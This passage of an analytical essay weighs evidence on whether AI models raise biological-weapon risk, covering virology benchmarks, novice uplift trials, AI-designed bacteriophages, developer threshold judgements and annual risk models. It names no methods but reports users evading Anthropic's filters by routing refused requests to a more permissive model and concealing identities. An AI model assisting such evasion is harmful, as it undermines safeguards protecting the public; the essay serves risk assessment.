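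The starting value of each number also matters, because a probability can't go above 100%. If half of all would-be attackers could already make a biological weapon work, better ability could at most double the risk. If only one in a thousand could, better ability could multiply the risk by up to a thousand, even if today's risk is the same in both cases.

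## Judging the evidence that AI lowers the barriers

The annual risk is the product of four numbers, and AI most directly affects one of them, the chance that an attacker could make a biological weapon work. Nobody can measure this chance, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. They instead measure performance on substitute tasks, such as answering virology questions or producing a harmless virus, each of which leaves out part of an attack.

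*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how reliably AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, ranks the testing methods by how close they come to real use. Tests of recall rank lowest, followed by tests of practical troubleshooting and then studies of whether AI changes what people can do. Two other kinds of evidence are harder to rank. Scientists have built viruses that AI designed, which is a physical result, but they were experts. AI companies can see what real users ask for, but they usually can't tell why.

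| Evidence | Who does the work | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question tests | The AI model alone | Whether the model has practical knowledge | The user and the laboratory |
| Computer-based uplift studies | Novices | Whether people get correct answers out of a model | The laboratory |
| Laboratory trials | Novices with materials provided | Whether people succeed at hands-on tasks | Obtaining materials, secrecy, and spreading an agent |
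| AI designs that scientists build | Experts | Whether a design works | What less skilled people could do |
| Companies' records of use | Real users | What people try to do with AI | Their purpose, and usually the outcome |

### Outscoring the virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, is the troubleshooting test that Moulange cited as evidence against the skill barrier. Its questions cover practical problems in virology experiments and exclude explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on it, even though the experts answered questions from their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question in such tests comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per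 question and could use any resource except AI or help from colleagues.

This scoring makes small differences in knowledge look large. If the judgements are independent, someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time will get the whole question right only 21% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time will get 48%. A model could therefore double an expert's score with a modest advantage on each statement. A virologist troubleshooting a failed experiment in practice would also have more than half an hour and could ask a colleague. The result does show that o3 had a lot of practical knowledge that many people had thought was hard to find outside a laboratory, but not that it was a better virologist than 94% of virologists.

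Later models have kept scoring well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a newer AI model that its developers tested on the 107 text-only questions in a July 2026 revision of the virology test. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions, and Beam was among the highest-scoring models. Beam's developers note that the virology test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. On World-Class Biology, a separate test of practical work with human pathogens, the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other, so that test is a poor guide to which of them would help an attacker most.

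### Novices at a computer

A model's knowledge only helps a novice who can get it out of the model and recognise when it is wrong. The first studies of this asked people to plan a biological attack on paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews four of them. In one, about a dozen students used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers found the results alarming, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND included such a group in a study of 45 people and found no significant difference between the plans. OpenAI also found no significant difference in a study of 100 people, half of whom had biology doctorates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't give enough detail for outsiders to assess the result.

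Peppin and colleagues concluded that AI at the time did not pose an immediate risk. That was a fair summary of the evidence in December 2024, although studies this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They also pointed out that better planning might not lead to more attacks, because a plan is only an early step.

Zhang and colleagues later found a much larger effect with models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for part of the study, Claude Opus 4. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written tests, alternating between AI and only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, each with either AI or only the internet. Across all the tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval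 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

The contrast with the earlier studies probably arose because the models were better, people had longer to work with them, and most of the tasks had definite answers, whereas the earlier researchers had to grade plans. The all-or-nothing scoring also accounts for part of the effect's size. On a question with seven statements, improving from 65% to 80% on each one raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 5% to 21%, which is also about a fourfold gain. Because only ten people took the written tests, the result is better evidence that the models helped than of how much they would help a typical novice.

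The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. The novices must have missed some of the available help by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. A model's high test score can therefore overstate what a novice would gain from it today, but the gap could shrink as people learn to use AI or leave more of the work to it. Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thinks a chatbot already offers much more than a web search because the user can keep coming back with new problems. (Enikos relays his remark from the New York Times.) Nearly 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

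### The Active Site trial

In 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, tested whether this kind of help carries over to the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest of its kind to be made public. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors.

The trial enrolled 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so some may have known the relevant theory. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, with their safety filters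 switched off.

Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for achieving it. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

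Together, the five tasks simulated producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants worked with a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the AI group was 27%.

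People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, this difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

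### Why the result is inconclusive

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that a trial with the same success rate would need a little over 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

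The main result does little to settle whether language models helped. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them in the AI group. If the models made no difference, about half of the nine should have come from that group, and if they doubled the chance of success, about two thirds should have. A count of four is about 2.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled success. Someone who had thought the two equally plausible should now put about 70% on no difference and 30% on a doubling. The evidence against a tripling is stronger, since the result is about 6.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it tripled success.

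Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which shares information across tasks while allowing for differences in difficulty and skill. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. This analysis uses more of the data than the main result does, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished. The 1.4 figure also applies to a single task, and the estimate for the core tasks was slightly lower, at 1.3.

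The researchers also broke the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who got that far was larger in the AI group. Anyone who reached a late step had also completed the earlier ones, so the same few people account for many of the 21, and the evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started.

The trial is more informative about the absolute size of the effect. The difference in completing the core tasks was −1.4 percentage points, with a standard 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7. Righetti's estimate of a higher annual risk partly assumes that AI would enable 10 more in every 100 science graduates to produce a pathogen as complex as influenza. The trial's result would be surprising if AI had helped its participants that much, although his scenario concerns different people and a harder task. So models from mid-2025 may well have doubled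 a novice's small chance of success, but they probably did not enable a large share of novices to succeed.

### What newer models might change

Participants' difficulties suggest where better AI would help. The models often gave them wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. These errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge, and newer models may make fewer of them. Hong and colleagues mention that biology-specific systems had already reduced such errors since the trial.

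Other difficulties came more from the users and the work itself. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because watching someone do a delicate task teaches things that text doesn't. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it increasingly felt they were missing out. A model with better answers would not necessarily fix these problems, though one that could watch a user's hands through a camera might.

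The trial also made success easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker working in secret, and harder in others. It provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. But participants had at most 156 hours and could not study at home or ask an experienced person for help, whereas a determined attacker could spend years.

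By early October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial using that year's models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still describes the evidence for uplift in the laboratory as mixed and suggests the gains are much larger for work on a computer. It also reports that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert at some design and automation tasks, and that AI systems have planned and carried out physical experiments using laboratory equipment. If such systems become widely available, a trial in which novices do all the laboratory work by hand will test only part of what AI can offer.

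According to the review, an expert from a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while an expert in the right field would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. No public trial as large as Active Site's has tested either group in the laboratory. Moulange and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both expect trained people to benefit first, so the best experiment so far tested the people AI is probably least able to help.

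Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that flawed safety assessments can create a false sense of security. The warning is reasonable for Active Site's result, because a headline of "no significant difference" is easy to mistake for proof of safety. But this doesn't mean that the risk is high, and the result doesn't support the claim that chatbots have already turned novices into virologists.

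### Viruses that AI designed

Biological design tools could help people make things that have never existed, whereas language models mostly help them do things that others have already done. The clearest evidence that design tools can do this comes from bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, took Evo 2, a model they had trained on DNA from millions of species, and trained it further on one family of small viruses that infect only *E. coli* and are harmless to people. According to the analysis that Enikos summarised, the model then generated hundreds of thousands of new genomes, and 16 of them led to working viruses.

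Dividing the sixteen working genomes by the hundreds of thousands of designs would give a misleading success rate, because researchers normally select only a small number of designs to build. It matters more that any of the complete genomes worked, since the genes of even a simple virus have to function together.

In 2024 Peppin and colleagues judged the danger from design tools to be limited, partly because the tools performed poorly outside simulations. They cited studies in which protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold were less useful for drug design than measured shapes. The phages are evidence against any general claim that AI designs don't work in the real world, but much weaker evidence that somebody could design a virus to cause an epidemic. The team started from a well-understood family of viruses and could safely test each design by exposing bacteria to it. Nobody has a comparable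 test of how a new virus would spread among people. Evo 2's developers also excluded viruses that infect humans and related species from its training data, so the experiment doesn't show what a model trained on them could do.

The researchers were experts with a good laboratory, so their work bears on the most damage that skilled people might do, and hardly at all on how many people could do any. In the hypothetical calculation at the end of the previous section, their work might change how many people a successful attack could kill, but it would not change the share of attackers who could make an existing weapon work.

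General models are also starting to do design work. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. This fits Moulange's expectation that people will increasingly do specialised biology through a general AI system, though it doesn't overturn Peppin and colleagues' earlier observation that general models struggled to outperform specialised ones. If Moulange is right, inexperience with design tools will be less of a barrier than it used to be.

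### What developers conclude about their own models

AI companies also test their models before release, often with safeguards removed, and judge whether each model has crossed a danger threshold. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) discusses sophisticated users separately. The company writes that its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help such users with dangerous research. It says that the evidence is no longer certain for its current models and that it can't give the same assurance about them. The two statements about Opus 4 are compatible, because a model could explain basic techniques to a beginner without being able to teach a virologist anything.

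Anthropic also distinguishes between known and novel weapons. In June 2026, it published a system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It treated both models as having reached its threshold for help with known weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. It still thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model below the novel-weapons threshold can still be dangerous, because a known pathogen could be enough for a serious attack.

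These judgements draw on tests of model versions that the public can't use, so they may reflect better information than any published study, but outsiders can't repeat the tests to check them. A company can move from "we can rule this out" to "we can't" because its model has improved, its tests have become too easy or its staff have become more cautious. The change is a reason to take uplift for experts more seriously, but it doesn't measure uplift. A laboratory trial that found a clear benefit would be much stronger evidence.

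### Anthropic's five cases

None of this evidence comes from people who might want a weapon. Anthropic's September report comes closer to this, since it describes real users working on pathogens and toxins. The company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved. It said the users were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm.

| Subject of the work | What Claude contributed | What Anthropic's filter did |
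|---|---|---|
| A grant application to study enhanced chikungunya virus at a military research institute | Later, editing of research documents, and code for the platform that served the researchers | Blocked the requests about the grant |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application on poxvirus genes, focused on weakening a virus | A complete draft in about an hour | Let it through |
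| A catalogue of venom proteins, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Help with the catalogue and with software for designing new molecules | Largely let it through |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | Help with the projects and their progress reports | Largely let it through |

Commentators disagreed about what the cases meant. Kristian Andersen, who studies the evolution of viruses, called the work just basic research and worried that companies could now decide which research should go ahead. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to determine whether and how the research was related to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know what the scientists had published, how they were funded, what connections their institution had and whether the country had an active programme. Wain-Hobson quotes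 both remarks from news coverage.

Wain-Hobson thinks the commentators missed the most suspicious fact, that all the users tried to hide who they were. He argues that conscientious researchers don't do that. But Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the regions where they worked, so any scientist there who wanted to use it would have had to conceal their location. An ordinary cancer researcher there is about as likely to do this as a weapons scientist, so concealment barely helps to tell them apart.

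Some other details are more suspicious. The chikungunya project was planned for a military institute. Its researchers used a platform that switched to a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, and the platform's operator was back within days of being banned. In the toxin case, the user told Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in official progress reports. Each of these facts is somewhat more likely if somebody had a weapon in mind, but each also has an innocent explanation. Military institutes study vaccines, researchers dislike having legitimate questions refused, and scientists may keep unpublished work confidential.

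Even knowing what a scientist intended might not show whether their work contributes to a weapon. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

In the five cases, people broke Anthropic's rules to do work that could be misused, but nobody outside the company has established whether they were trying to make weapons, doing ordinary research or something else. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told Volz it was "an incredibly nuanced situation". Google told the BBC about a more explicit request, in which somebody tried to get a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents from its Gemini model. Such an open request can be a sign of an amateur, because a sophisticated attacker would presumably disguise the question.

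The cases also don't show how common worrying use is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts and called most of them ordinary civilian science. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* wrongly described all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* wrongly reported that the five cases provide evidence of the models' capability. Anthropic had written that its tests provide that evidence, and it offered the cases as evidence of how people use the models, which the tests can't show.

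The "very, very worried" comment that Wain-Hobson credits to Kevin Esvelt may not be his. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), which the physician Céline Gounder posted on the day the cases became public, has a section headed "I am very, very worried". Whoever made the comment, it is compatible with Koblentz's, since a person can worry about where such research may lead without thinking that these scientists were building a weapon.

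Claude's contribution matters more than the scientists' intentions in judging whether AI lowers the barriers. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur in Paris, said he saw no case in the report that would have been impossible without AI. He also thought that AI puts such methods within reach of more people, and that the risk of it discovering entirely new ways to make pathogens more harmful was "very real". Anthropic's assessment of the bird flu case supports his first point. The company judged that its weaker models had given the researcher limited, mostly clerical help, but that its stronger ones would have given substantially more.

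In the poxvirus case, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, drafted the hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. That could have saved the applicant weeks of work. But the applicant was from a state-associated laboratory that said it had high-containment facilities, and scientists there could presumably have written the application themselves.

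## Building an annual risk estimate

Even a trial that clearly showed AI helping novices in the laboratory would not establish how likely an epidemic is. Righetti built his GovAI model to turn evidence of such help into an estimate of that likelihood. He multiplies a chain of estimates, as in the earlier example that compared explanations for the rarity of attacks. The numbers in that example were invented, but his come from data, interviews and surveys.

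The model covers only lone attackers, meaning individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It leaves out laboratory accidents and attacks by states or organisations like Aum Shinrikyo. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

### From people to an epidemic

Righetti starts with people who could afford the equipment and divides them into three groups: biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training, graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. For each group, he estimates how many could make a known virus in a laboratory, and how many of those would succeed outside it, where they would also have to obtain materials, escape detection and release the virus. The attempt rate is the chance that any given person with this ability attacks in a given year.

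| | Biologists with doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would also succeed outside it | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Able people | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Annual chance of an attack | 0.60% | 0.20% | 0.07% |

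The three groups together have about a 0.87% chance of producing an attack in a given year. Righetti's fifth input is a 20% chance that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people, which makes the annual probability of such an epidemic about 0.17%, or one in nearly 600 years. Biologists with doctorates are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for about 70% of the risk.

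The evidence for the laboratory row conflicts. In an earlier study, 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. After Righetti adjusted for people giving up, a larger survey implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for biologists. He assumes that only about 8% of those willing to spend a month would keep at it for a year. Most of the graduates' successes in the survey came from that minority, so AI would have to make novices much faster to help the many who quit sooner.

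The row below it gives success rates, although Righetti's summary labels them as the share of people "caught or stopped". Someone who took the label literally would get almost the same total but wrongly attribute most of the risk to people without doctorates. Righetti also gives the figure for people without doctorates as 26% in some tables and 50% in the text, but this only moves the final estimate between 0.16% and 0.20%.

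These success rates apply to people who have already managed the laboratory work and are presumably more capable than average. Righetti raised the rates for that reason, whereas Montague treated his steps as independent.

He reached the 20% by multiplying a 40% chance that some known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would identify it, and an 80% chance that it would then spread widely. This comes to 16%, which he rounded up. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts and withheld details for security reasons, so outsiders can't properly check this input.

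### Why the published figure is 0.15%

Righetti has a computer pick a value for each input from its plausible range, multiply the values, and repeat this 100,000 times. The median result is 0.15%, and 90% of the results fall between 0.02% and 1.4%.

The median is close to 0.17%, but partly by luck. Several values in the table are nearer to the average of a lopsided range than to its median. For example, the laboratory success rate for STEM graduates is 1%, within a range of 0.1% to 4% whose geometric mean is about 0.6%. Using geometric means throughout would lower the result to about 0.1%. But adding up three uncertain groups raises the median again, because a high value in any one of them makes the total high.

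A single probability for next year should be the average of the possible risks, so the median is the wrong summary here too. If you think the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, your probability of an epidemic next year is 0.55%. If the simulation's results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a range of 0.02% to 1.4% around a median of 0.15% implies an average of about 0.35%.

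The gap is larger for deaths. Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the model's sixth input, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The reported 2,000 expected deaths a year is again the median of the simulated results, and the average would be roughly four times as high.

### Adding AI to the model

Righetti's main AI scenario has two conditions. A controlled trial would have to find that AI enables 10 more in every 100 STEM graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza within three months, and a panel of experts would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. He assumes no new safeguards. (The Active Site trial found no sign of so large an effect.)

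The median annual probability then rises to about 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Multiplying the published values gives 1.4%, which is above the simulated median for much the same reasons as in the baseline calculation. The first condition alone explains less than half of the increase. Righetti also assumes that AI helps the other two groups and that more people without doctorates try. The table below adds these changes one at a time.

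| Assumption added | Annual probability, from published values |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.17% |
| Laboratory success among STEM graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| It also doubles among biologists and rises from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else | 0.81% |
| Attempt rates double among STEM graduates and everyone else | 1.38% |

Without the higher attempt rates, the risk grows a little under fivefold instead of eightfold. Reducing the simulated median in the same proportion gives about 0.6% a year. Some increase in attempts is plausible, since a person who expects a 20% chance of success after three months is more likely to start than one who expects 1% after a year. But Righetti has no data on the size of the increase. One reviewer of the model refused to raise the rate because that seemed "too speculative", and two others made similar points.

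The success rates outside the laboratory stay the same in this scenario, even though AI helps with planning. Righetti reasons that people who needed AI to get through the laboratory work would be less capable than those who managed alone, and that this roughly cancels out AI's help with planning.

In this scenario, biologists' share of the risk also falls from about 70% to under 20%, because so many graduates become able to attack. But if AI helps trained people first, as Moulange and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expect, the early stages of any increase could look quite different.

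In another scenario, AI also helps identify a more dangerous virus. The median annual probability rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

### Where the attempt rate comes from

Righetti counts a person as making an attempt if they spend at least a month in a given year seriously trying to make a virus in order to start an epidemic. Nobody has counted such people, so he looks for comparison classes, which are groups of similar events that are better documented.

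| Comparison class | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Known pursuit of biological agents by STEM graduates | About 0.01 | Reasonable guide |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix | Reasonable guide |
| People whose beliefs might justify an epidemic, multiplied by the share who act on extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Probably too low |
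| Survey answers about STEM graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Probably too high |

The first rate uses the 13 known cases since 1993. About half of the people whose education is known had a degree, so he assumes six or seven cases among 21 million graduates over 30 years. This count includes some people who would never have wanted an epidemic, and it presumably leaves out cases that were never discovered. He assumes that these two errors roughly cancel.

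Righetti's main text and appendix give different assassination rates because of an arithmetic error. The main text divides the 32 known plots since the Second World War by 400 million person-years, which gives about 0.1 plots per million person-years. But an average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years, so the rate is one plot per 400 million person-years, as in the appendix. This comparison therefore supports a rate more than thirty times lower than the main text suggests.

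For the third class, he estimates that 0.05% to 0.5% of American adults hold beliefs, such as hatred of humanity, whose extreme versions could justify an epidemic. He then takes the share who act on extreme beliefs from data on jihadist and far-right violence. But he partly infers the number of believers from the size of online forums, where many people aren't serious, and the method misses anyone without an ideology.

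The appendix combines these approaches into a best guess of one attempt per billion people per year, or 0.001 per million. The model uses 0.03 per million for STEM graduates, thirty times that rate. If the lower rate applied to all three groups, the annual probability of an epidemic would be about 0.003%.

The rate for biologists matters even more because they account for most of the baseline risk. Only the survey gives a separate figure for them. Righetti sets their rate at ten times the graduates' rate, arguing that experts are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed, and citing the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins. His reviewers disagreed about whether scientific training makes a person more or less likely to turn to terrorism. If biologists were no more inclined to attack than other graduates, the baseline would fall from 0.17% to about 0.06%.

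The attempt rate is therefore the weakest input. Researchers could run another laboratory trial to learn how many graduates can make a virus, but they can't find out by experiment how many people want to start an epidemic. Intelligence agencies may know more, as Righetti notes, but outsiders can't use that information.

Errors in the attempt rate and errors about ability also multiply each other. If only the laboratory success rate among STEM graduates is changed, to 10%, the model gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If only the attempt rate among graduates is changed, to one per million, it gives fewer than 33,000. With both changes, it gives more than 100,000.

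### What the record and the reviewers add

The absence of such attacks over 25 years is only a weak check on this estimate. If the annual chance of an attack, including one that fails to spread, is 0.87%, the chance of 25 years without one is about 80%. That chance would fall to about 10% if every attempt rate were ten times higher, and rise to 98% if every rate were ten times lower. The record is therefore some evidence against much higher rates, but it doesn't count against much lower ones. Even the evidence against higher rates assumes that somebody would have noticed a release that failed to spread.

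Failed attempts provide another check on the model. Applying the attempt rates to everyone in the model, including people who could never succeed, gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year. The 13 known cases amount to 0.4 a year, and not all of those people wanted an epidemic. So if the model is right, at least five in six attempts stay hidden. This is conceivable because a person can work alone for a month and give up without telling anyone. Three quarters of the predicted attempts come from the "everyone else" group, who hardly ever succeed, so cutting their attempt rate to a tenth of its current value would lower the risk of an epidemic only from 0.17% to 0.16%.

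In March and April 2025, six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Each then gave a final estimate, which could differ from the one their values implied. The median across the 11 was 0.1% a year without the AI advance and 0.6% with it, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%. The specialists expected AI to give fewer additional people the ability to attack than Righetti did. Their median rose from 75,000 people to 350,000, while Righetti's estimate rose from 89,000 to 981,000.

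This is weaker support than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. Even so, their individual estimates varied widely, and for some inputs one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's.

### Asking for the answer directly

The alternative to calculating the risk from its components is to ask people to estimate it directly. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. Both groups estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change under 13 scenarios for AI's capabilities.

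The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test described earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the superforecasters' results similar, but its summary gives no separate figures for them.

The institute's 0.3% supports Righetti's 0.15% less than it appears to, because the two estimates cover different events. Righetti suggests that laboratory accidents explain part of the gap, but the institute's event also includes states and larger groups and has a higher death threshold. The threshold probably makes little difference, because Righetti assumes that nearly all epidemics in his model would kill more than 100,000 people. If both medians were right, everything he leaves out would add only about 0.15 percentage points. That seems low if people caused the 1977 influenza pandemic,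 although laboratories may be safer now.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. On other questions from the same survey, which Righetti used, estimates of how many STEM graduates could make a virus ranged over several powers of ten. Answers about whether a design capable of causing an epidemic already exists clustered at two extremes, so a median between them may represent a view that hardly any respondent holds.

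The experts' answers are also somewhat inconsistent. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 1.5% if AI got a high test score. A test score is only indirect evidence that AI helps people in a laboratory, so the first estimate should be at least as high as the second. Perhaps the experts took the score as a sign of more powerful AI in general. If AI enabled half of STEM graduates to make the virus, Righetti's model would give a risk of about 4.5%, even though it excludes states and accidents.

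OpenAI's o3 has since reached the test score, years before most participants expected. The survey doesn't show how they would have answered had they known this, so 1.5% may not be the experts' current estimate. Learning that AI passed so early could lead them to decide that the test is a poorer sign of danger than they had thought.

Its results on safeguards are more encouraging. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts, two measures together lowered the median forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase. One would require developers to keep the weights of the most capable models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private and to protect the models against users trying to bypass their restrictions. The other would require companies in major economies that make DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. These forecasts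 assume that governments and companies adopt the measures.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

One objection to such estimates is false precision. Righetti's tables give the AI scenario's median as 1.05%, which looks like a measurement even though the range around it is 85-fold. That range may also be too narrow. It covers uncertainty about the inputs, but the model's structure may be wrong too, and people lose track of their own beliefs in a long calculation. One of his reviewers wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

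Righetti's 0.15%, the reviewers' 0.1% and the survey's 0.3% are also far from independent. Righetti used the institute's survey to help set his laboratory success rates, then compared his estimate with the same survey's baseline. He hadn't seen the baseline when he made his estimate, which makes the comparison more useful. But the institute also recommended his five superforecasters because of their work on the survey. The closeness of the three estimates is therefore only weak evidence that they are accurate.

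No one can properly check these numbers either. JASON's objection to models of events that have never happened fully applies here. Righetti himself cites the analysts Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar methods to estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

He replies that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that a simple model makes their assumptions visible. This defense is sound but limited. A person who calls the risk "low" has also made assumptions about how many people want to start an epidemic, but has given others no calculation to check. Writing the steps down also shows which disagreements matter. The confusion over success rates outside the laboratory barely changes the estimate, while the choice of attempt rate can change it more than fiftyfold.

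The model's comparisons are more reliable than its absolute figures, so the conclusion that risk is several times higher in the AI scenario is much safer than the estimate of 1% a year. If every attempt rate were wrong by the same factor, the AI scenario would still be about five times as risky as the baseline, before counting any increase in attempts. That ratio could also be wrong, and would be about nine if biologists were no more inclined to attack than other graduates.

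Rough numbers can also be enough for a decision. The safeguards in the survey lowered the experts' estimate by 0.85 percentage points. At Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that would prevent about 21,000 expected deaths a year. If the true figure were ten times lower, the safeguards would still prevent about 2,100, which could justify a modest cost. The same numbers are too rough for a choice that depends on whether the annual risk is 0.15% or 0.3%.

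## Estimating when, and how past forecasts did

Adding a deadline turns an annual probability into a dated forecast. At 0.15% a year, for example, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths is about 1.5% over ten years. Security specialists have been making dated forecasts of biological attacks since at least 2005, and several of their deadlines have passed.

### The Lugar survey

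In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005) wrote in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* that the "combined risk of a WMD attack over five years is as high as 50%". He used WMD, or weapons of mass destruction, to mean nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

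He had asked about each kind of weapon separately and had not asked anyone for that combined number. For biology, he asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities in the next 5 years".

| Kind of attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
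| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar warned against simply compounding the four answers, because the risks are not independent. Yet compounding the medians gives 48% over five years and 67% over ten, close to his own figures of 50% and 70%. If the same few groups were behind several of these risks, the chance of at least one attack would be lower, perhaps as low as the 25% for a radiological attack alone. Biological attacks account for only about six points of the 48%.

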